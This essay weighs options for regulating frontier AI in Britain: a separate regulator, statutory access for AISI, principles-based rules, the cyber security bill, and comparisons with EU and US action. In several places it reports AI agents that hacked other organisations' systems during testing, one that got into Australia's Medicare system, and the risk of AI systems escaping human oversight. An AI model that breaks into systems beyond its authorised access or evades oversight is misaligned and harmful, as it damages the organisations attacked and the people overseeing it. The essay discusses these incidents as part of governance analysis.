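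Drugs, however, are much simpler to test than AI models. Researchers testing a cancer drug can measure whether tumours shrink and how long patients live, but no comparable measure exists for a model with thousands of uses. Drug trials also take years. Regulation is also weaker once a drug is on sale. In one study of European cancer medicines, companies failed to complete 47% of the follow-up work on time. Such delays would matter more for AI, because developers often update a model after its release.

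*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* explains that American aviation regulators first certify the design of an aircraft and its parts, then separately approve a manufacturer to build duplicates. Since copies of an AI model are identical, one approval could cover all of them until the developer changed the model. But engineers know what an airliner is for and understand most of the ways it can fail, which is less true of frontier AI. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 briefing, Britain's aviation regulator also regards trust between countries and compliance with international safety standards as vital. Governments have not agreed comparable standards for AI.

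Financial regulation is the closest model for supervising the developer itself. Bank regulators authorise a company, check its senior managers and keep watching it as its products change, rather than approving each transaction. This suits a developer that releases a new model every few months. The Bank of England also runs stress tests to assess whether each large bank would survive several shocks at once. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes an early warning and response system for frontier AI that borrows from this approach. For instance, a regulator could ask a developer to show how it would respond if someone stole its weights while its agents were misbehaving at hundreds of customers. This would test the company's preparations without requiring anyone to foresee every misuse.

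An AI stress test would be less exact than a bank's, because AI has no equivalent of the capital a bank holds against losses. Parliament also built much of the present system of bank regulation after the crash of 2007–8, when regulators could see what had gone wrong. Davies and Smakman do not think this is a reason to wait for an AI disaster. They argue that governments often need regulation to gather the evidence, and can strengthen the rules as they learn.

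All three sectors have much bigger regulators than embryology. In 2022 the Civil Aviation Authority spent about £140 million and had about 1,270 staff, and the medicines regulator was only slightly smaller. Even AISI's budget looks small for a body that would have to inspect, license and supervise all of frontier AI.

Any of these regulators would struggle to weigh the benefits of a general-purpose technology. Willetts complains that the aviation regulator understands the risk of a drone hitting an aircraft better than the chance that a drone will save someone from climbing a tower to inspect it. Falls from height killed 50 workers in Britain in 2023–24. Willetts wants ministers to tell regulators to give such benefits more weight. Davies and Smakman warn that duties to promote growth or innovation can compromise safety, and report that about two-thirds of drugs approved by faster routes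 did no better than existing alternatives.

Willetts is right about the gap in knowledge, which would be even wider for AI than for drones. But a regulator with a duty to promote AI would find it hard to refuse a licence to a company that promised new medicines and thousands of jobs. The HFEA largely avoids this conflict because Parliament has already decided which benefits can justify embryo research. For AI, Parliament could give the licensing body a short list of severe dangers to prevent and leave ministers to argue publicly for any exception.

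## Whether AI needs a separate regulator, a stronger institute or neither

In autumn 2026 two parliamentary committees called for new laws on AI and a new body to enforce them. One wanted a regulator that could stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model, and the other wanted a regulator for AI as a whole. Ministers had accepted neither proposal by early December. They would rather agree principles with other countries first, and have meanwhile sought narrower powers through a cyber security bill. Parliament could take a smaller step by giving AISI a legal right to test models without creating a regulator.

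### Ten gaps in the law

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, contains the plan aimed most directly at frontier AI. Liam Byrne's committee calls AISI's work invaluable but warns that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about safety. Complaints about access predate the dispute over Mythos 5.1. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, another Commons committee found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models, and asked the next government to identify any company that had refused.

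The committee lists ten gaps in British law, half of which concern the period before a model is released. Nobody has defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk is too much. AISI has no legal right to see a model, and no independent body has to verify a company's safety claims. Companies can release a model without producing evidence that it is safe. Controls on training, on containing a model during tests and on a company's own use of an unreleased model are also too weak.

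The other five gaps concern release and its consequences. No public body can restrict or halt a model's deployment, and there are too few safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights. Companies do not have to report incidents. People harmed by AI lack adequate ways to get compensation, and employees who reveal dangers lack adequate protection.

A right to test finished models would cover only part of this list. The AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 did so while their developers were still testing them, so a regulator with power only over releases could not have intervened. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute also says that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

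The missing definitions will be the hardest gap to fill, and several other gaps depend on them. A regulator with the power to stop a training run needs to know what would justify stopping one. The committee thinks the government, which answers to Parliament, must decide what risk is acceptable, and that scientists should advise it.

It also argues that no single kind of law is likely to be enough. It recommends specific rules for known dangers, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The general duty would matter most for dangers that nobody has foreseen, because a company could break it without breaking any specific rule.

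### Separating the adviser from the regulator

The committee would keep AISI as a technical adviser and give a new regulator the power to delay or stop training and release. Suppose AISI found that an unfinished model could break into hospital networks and that its safeguards were easy to bypass. Today AISI could only warn the developer and ministers. Under the committee's plan, it could give its evidence to the regulator, which could order the developer to wait until the safeguards worked.

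One reason to separate the adviser that tests AI models from the regulator is that testing and regulating require different judgments. Testers can estimate how often a model succeeds at an attack, but their expertise does not qualify them to decide how much risk the public should bear in exchange for the model's benefits. A body that did both jobs might also be reluctant to publish a test result that made one of its earlier approvals look careless. If a separate adviser publishes its findings, outsiders can see when the regulator has overruled it.

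A less convincing argument for separation is that developers will keep sharing sensitive information with AISI if it cannot punish them. A developer would know that anything AISI found might reach the regulator within days, and its lawyers would probably treat a visit from AISI as an inspection. Separation would preserve some of the present trust only if the law said which findings AISI had to pass on. The law could, for example, require AISI to report severe dangers but let it keep routine research confidential.

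The main argument against separation is that a regulator without its own specialists would have to accept AISI's view, or the company's, without being able to judge between them. Passing evidence between the two bodies also takes time, and a developer may plan to release its model within weeks. The HFEA avoided both problems by inspecting clinics itself and convening outside scientists on mitochondrial donation, an unusually difficult subject. An AI regulator could likewise have a small technical staff who understood AISI's tests well enough to question them.

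To make the regulator fully independent, the committee's plan would also need to protect AISI. If an Act established the regulator but left AISI as a unit in the Cabinet Office, ministers could not overrule the regulator's decisions but could still replace the people who supplied its evidence.

A duty to respond would help, but it would have to set a much shorter deadline than the one in the Climate Change Act, which gives ministers months to answer an annual report. If AISI warned of a severe danger from an unreleased model, the regulator should have to give a decision with reasons before the release went ahead. Some of those reasons would have to stay confidential at first, because describing a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. A committee of MPs could read them in private, and the regulator could publish them once the danger had passed. Ministers would need a separate duty to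 reply to AISI's advice on the law itself, which the regulator could not change.

### One regulator for every use of AI

The Joint Committee on Human Rights had published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) two months earlier, on 14 September. The committee, which has members from both Houses, had been studying AI since July 2025 and had received more than 70 written submissions. It was mostly concerned with people subject to decisions involving AI. Its examples included software that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, or scanned faces in public without consent.

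The committee found that many regulators deal with some of these harms but that no single body coordinates them, so a victim may find that nobody can help. It also found that powerful developers can pass legal liability on to the smaller organisations that use their systems. It proposes an AI bill and a single new regulator. The law would ban the most dangerous uses and control others according to their risk, with strong sanctions. The report's chapter on remedies also covers prior approval for high-risk activities.

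Existing regulators have tried to coordinate without a new law. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) explains that the regulators for communications, competition, data protection and financial conduct set up a forum in 2020 to share good practice and avoid duplication. The human rights committee still found gaps six years later, which suggests that voluntary coordination has limits, since a forum cannot give its members powers that none of them has.

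A single regulator would need people who understood employment law, policing and welfare benefits, as well as people who could supervise the training of a frontier model. It could not study a few topics at a time, as the RCEP did, because a worker who has lost a job cannot be expected to wait three years for it to look at recruitment software.

Daily complaints about unfair decisions could also crowd out work on frontier AI, where a catastrophe might never happen and would generate few complaints beforehand. The opposite happened in 2023, when ministers turned their attention to frontier AI and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation lost influence. A separate frontier regulator would avoid this competition but would not help the prisoner or the worker. The two committees are trying to prevent different harms, and Parliament could adopt parts of both plans.

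### Principles instead of detailed rules

In 2025, Ritchie and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposed a regulator that would oversee only the most advanced AI development. They would leave most other harms to existing law, with updated rules on discrimination, copyright and AI agents. Their regulator would be flexible and "principles-based", which generally means that the law states the result a company must achieve and lets the company decide how.

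A detailed security rule, for example, might require a developer to store its model's weights in a particular kind of building with a particular kind of encryption. A principle would instead require it to protect the weights from any thief it could reasonably expect. The developer would explain its precautions, and the regulator would decide whether they were good enough. If thieves found a new method, the developer would have to respond at once, even though the rules had not changed.

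This suits a technology that changes every few months, and it would be a smaller change to British practice than a full code of AI rules. The government acknowledged in its 2021 AI strategy that relying on existing regulators could lead to contradictory rules and overlapping responsibilities. Ritchie and colleagues note that the government elected in 2024 promised to legislate on the most powerful systems. More than two years later, it has not introduced such a bill.

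How well a principle works depends on the regulator's ability to apply it. An inspector can easily check whether a laboratory has followed a specific instruction, but needs considerable knowledge to tell a company's security engineers that their precautions are inadequate. Companies would also be less certain whether they were complying, since reasonable people can disagree about whether a precaution was sufficient. To avoid the weakness of the HFEA's Code of Practice, Parliament would have to make the AI principles binding, and probably add a few fixed rules, such as a deadline for reporting a theft of model weights.

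### A legal right of access for AISI

The smallest change would be to give AISI a statutory right to test certain models. The law would have to specify which models it covers, how long before release AISI could test them, and whether testers would get access to a version without safeguards. It would also need a penalty for refusal and a rule to protect trade secrets. AISI would still publish findings and give advice, but it could not block a release.

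This option is attractive because AISI already has the staff. Developers could no longer avoid testing when they expected a bad result, and AISI's scientists would not have to become enforcement officers. If companies usually fixed the problems AISI found, access alone might achieve much of what a regulator would. But access would not help when a developer knew about a danger and chose to release the model anyway.

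Because AISI is not a separate legal body, Parliament would probably give the right of access to a minister, who would exercise it through AISI. This could give ministers more power without making AISI more independent. Parliament could avoid this by also putting AISI on a statutory footing, giving it a protected right to publish and requiring ministers to answer its advice.

AISI is not asking for regulatory powers. In October it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", and offered to help the industry develop good practice that might later become formal standards. This fits its present role, but a unit of the Cabinet Office could hardly campaign publicly for powers that ministers had not offered.

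### International principles before a British bill

Andy Burnham wants Britain to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to secure an agreement on principles for AI, which he calls the "Manchester Compact". Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* reported in December 2026 that he thought such principles should come before the dedicated AI bill that the human rights committee had called for.

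There is a reasonable case for this order. Ritchie and colleagues point out that Britain lacks America's direct influence over the AI industry and the EU's power to shape markets. A developer could ignore a strict British law much more easily than the same rule in every large economy. Britain might also have to rewrite its law if the G20 later agreed to something different.

But if Britain waits for the G20, it may get only vague wording or no agreement at all, because the group includes both the United States and China. The compact would also need national laws to take effect, and until Britain passed one, the independent experts it envisages would have no legal right to enter a British laboratory. Ministers adopted the 60% carbon target without waiting for other countries, partly to lead the negotiations. A British law on incident reporting could help Britain lead on AI in the same way,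 and would be unlikely to conflict with whatever the G20 decided.

Alongside its domestic recommendations, the business committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention in 2027.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Ministers have acted on some issues without waiting for the G20. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would mainly protect the computer networks that essential services such as energy, health and drinking water depend on. An affected organisation would have to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning about a serious incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) adds that some incidents would have to be reported even if no service had yet stopped working.

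In October Narayan told Parliament that ministers were considering how to extend the bill to cover AI-driven attacks and the risk of losing control of AI systems. He mentioned reporting near misses and investigating AI incidents better. These proposals correspond roughly to one of the business committee's ten gaps. He promised only to explore how British expertise in computer hardware could help with another, the independent verification of companies' claims.

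A week later the government tabled an amendment on AI. Accounts of it differ. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would set the details in secondary legislation (rules made under an Act) after consulting industry. Smith (2026), in a critical article for UnHerd, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refused. On her reading, if an energy company used a model, the model's developer could fall under the law as a critical supplier.

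The purpose that ministers give does not rule out much wider powers, and this will matter most when they write the detailed rules. Parliament can approve or reject secondary legislation but can rarely amend it. That worked for mitochondrial donation because the Act had already named the one purpose for which ministers could make an exception. A broad clause on AI would leave Parliament with much less control.

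Smith also objects to how late the clause appeared. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) shows that the Commons finished its main work on the bill on 16 June, four months before ministers tabled the amendment. MPs considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December, so the clause was not yet law at the start of December.

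In June some MPs had proposed a much more drastic measure. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let ministers obtain "last-resort" powers in an AI emergency. It covered AI systems that might escape human oversight as well as attacks by hostile states. Such powers could help in a crisis but would do little to prevent one, because ministers would still have no routine way to find out what developers were training.

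Ministers introduced the bill in November 2025, and the two Houses were still exchanging amendments more than a year later. At a similar pace, a dedicated AI bill introduced after the G20 presidency might not become law until 2029, the year by which Britain must hold its next general election.

| Option | Independence from ministers | Expertise | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AISI as it is | Low | High for frontier AI | None |
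| Give AISI legal access | Low, unless it also gets a statutory footing | High for frontier AI | Demand a model for testing |
| New frontier regulator advised by AISI | Potentially high, if an Act protects both bodies | High, if the regulator can question AISI's evidence | Delay or stop training and release |
| Single AI regulator | Potentially high | Spread across many fields | Enforce bans and impose sanctions |
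| Principles-based frontier regulator | Potentially high | Needs the most skilled judgement | Depends on whether the principles are binding |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Low, because ministers write the detailed rules | Strong on cyber security | Require incident reports, and perhaps testing |

No option in the table automatically includes a duty to respond to AISI's advice, but Parliament could add one to any of them, including the first. Adding this duty would be the easiest improvement to the present arrangement, because it requires neither a new body nor a developer's consent.

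### What legal force has achieved in Europe and America

The European Union has the kind of law that the British committees want. According to TNW, since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models, after both disclosed that their agents had hacked other systems. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations, perhaps that month. A British minister could have asked the same questions, but the companies could have declined to answer without breaking any law.

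The powers in the European Act have been less useful before a model's release. Investigations take months, and companies can release several new models in that time. Some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption applies to companies' internal tests, in which case the law may not cover the stage of development at which the agents escaped. A British law would need to cover internal testing explicitly.

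The American government acted much faster in June, when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice, although the president's executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. The government could do this without a specialised regulator because the companies were under its jurisdiction and had a lot to lose by defying it.

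The US government's intervention may also explain some of AISI's trouble. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from the latest models before AISI resumed its work in October. OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra in late August, so the block either came later or did not apply to every company. If the block kept AISI from getting Mythos 5.1, a British right of access would not have helped much, since Anthropic would presumably have obeyed its own government.

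In October the White House and leading AI companies turned to a voluntary agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. Companies have more reason to keep a promise to a government that has already shown it can stop their sales. Britain would be unwise to conclude from the American agreement that a voluntary system works as well for a government without that power.

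### The risk of losing access to foreign models

Smith's strongest objection is that Britain needs American and Chinese models more than their developers need British customers. In October a researcher using OpenAI's tools found a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. If developers withheld their best models from Britain, British companies would find such flaws more slowly than criminals would.

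She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. This supports her warning that strict laws can delay access, but the gap between Britain and the EU is only four percentage points. The British delays occurred without any general AI law, so most of the problem must have other causes, such as privacy rules or a company's commercial priorities. Enforcement of the EU's new powers might still widen the gap.

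The danger that developers abandon the British market would depend on the design of the law. An open-ended approval process is more likely to drive them away than a requirement to hand over a model for two weeks of tests. Parliament could also let the regulator approve a model for hospitals and security teams before its general release. A company could still refuse to serve Britain, and a regulator that failed to account for this could leave the country less safe.

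A British regulator could at least interview senior staff and inspect research at one of the leading developers, Google DeepMind, which began in London and still has its headquarters there. Smith says that Britain has no general-purpose developer of its own, which is true in terms of ownership. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that most of the leading companies are outside British jurisdiction, and is particularly concerned about cheap Chinese open-weight models, which neither a regulator nor a stronger AISI could recall after publication.

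### Capture by the industry

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. In 2024 a Lords committee warned that the risk of capture in AI was "real and growing" as a few companies competed to dominate the market, according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers.

A regulator of frontier AI would be unusually exposed to pressure from the companies it regulated because there would be so few of them. They would know more than its staff about their own models and could offer those staff much higher salaries. Charging the companies fees would add to the pressure. If five developers shared the cost equally, each would supply 20% of the regulator's income, whereas even a large clinic supplies only a tiny share of the HFEA's. Parliament could reduce this pressure by fixing a levy in law, so that no company could threaten to stop paying.

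The risk of capture is also a reason to keep the adviser separate from the regulator, since a company would have to influence both bodies to suppress an unwelcome finding. But AISI and a new regulator would recruit from the same small group of people, many of whom have worked for the companies or hope to. A chair from outside the industry would help, as would rules against moving straight from the regulator to a developer, though such rules would also put off some good candidates. A principles-based regulator is most vulnerable to capture, because its officials have the most discretion and can relax a standard without changing any published rule.

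AISI's present arrangement offers no refuge from the problem, since it depends on the companies' goodwill.

### Slower innovation and scarce staff

Peers have argued about whether new rules would harm British business. In January one complained that companies had to prepare for "potentially heavy-handed measures" while being "left in a state of flux" (Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026)). In June another called it a "falsehood" that Britain must choose between regulation and innovation (Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026)). The January complaint partly supports legislating, because companies can plan more easily for a rule they dislike than for one that ministers have promised since 2024 and never described.

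The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee uses an OECD estimate that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth, which it calculates would be worth up to £38 billion a year in extra output. The committee argues that Britain will get these gains only if people trust AI. This is plausible, given what distrust did to GM crops, but the public has taken up AI much faster than it took to GM food, so trust may matter less than the committee thinks. The gains also come mostly from businesses using AI, and a law that applied to a handful of frontier developers would affect a British accountancy firm only if it delayed the software the firm uses.

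Incident reporting should be cheaper than licensing, but it needs careful definitions. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Infosecurity Magazine that the success of incident reporting would depend on which organisations it covered and what counted as an incident. She pointed out that it had taken months for anyone to detect and disclose that an OpenAI agent had got into Australia's Medicare system. A 24-hour deadline starts only when a company knows about an incident, so the rules would also need to require developers to monitor their agents. Baker's company has a commercial interest in recommending such monitoring, but the requirement is sensible anyway.

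A shortage of skilled staff may limit all of these plans more than anything else. The business committee insists that the government cannot manage AI safety without people who have the right skills. If a new regulator recruited 30 of AISI's hundred or so specialists, the country would have a weaker adviser and an inexperienced regulator. AISI could instead lend the regulator staff for a year or two while it trained its own, and the two could share testing equipment.

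A right of access could start sooner, because AISI's teams already know how to use it. A power to stop training would need more preparation, because the regulator would have to employ people who could review a test result overnight, issue an order the next morning and defend it in court against some of the richest companies in the world.
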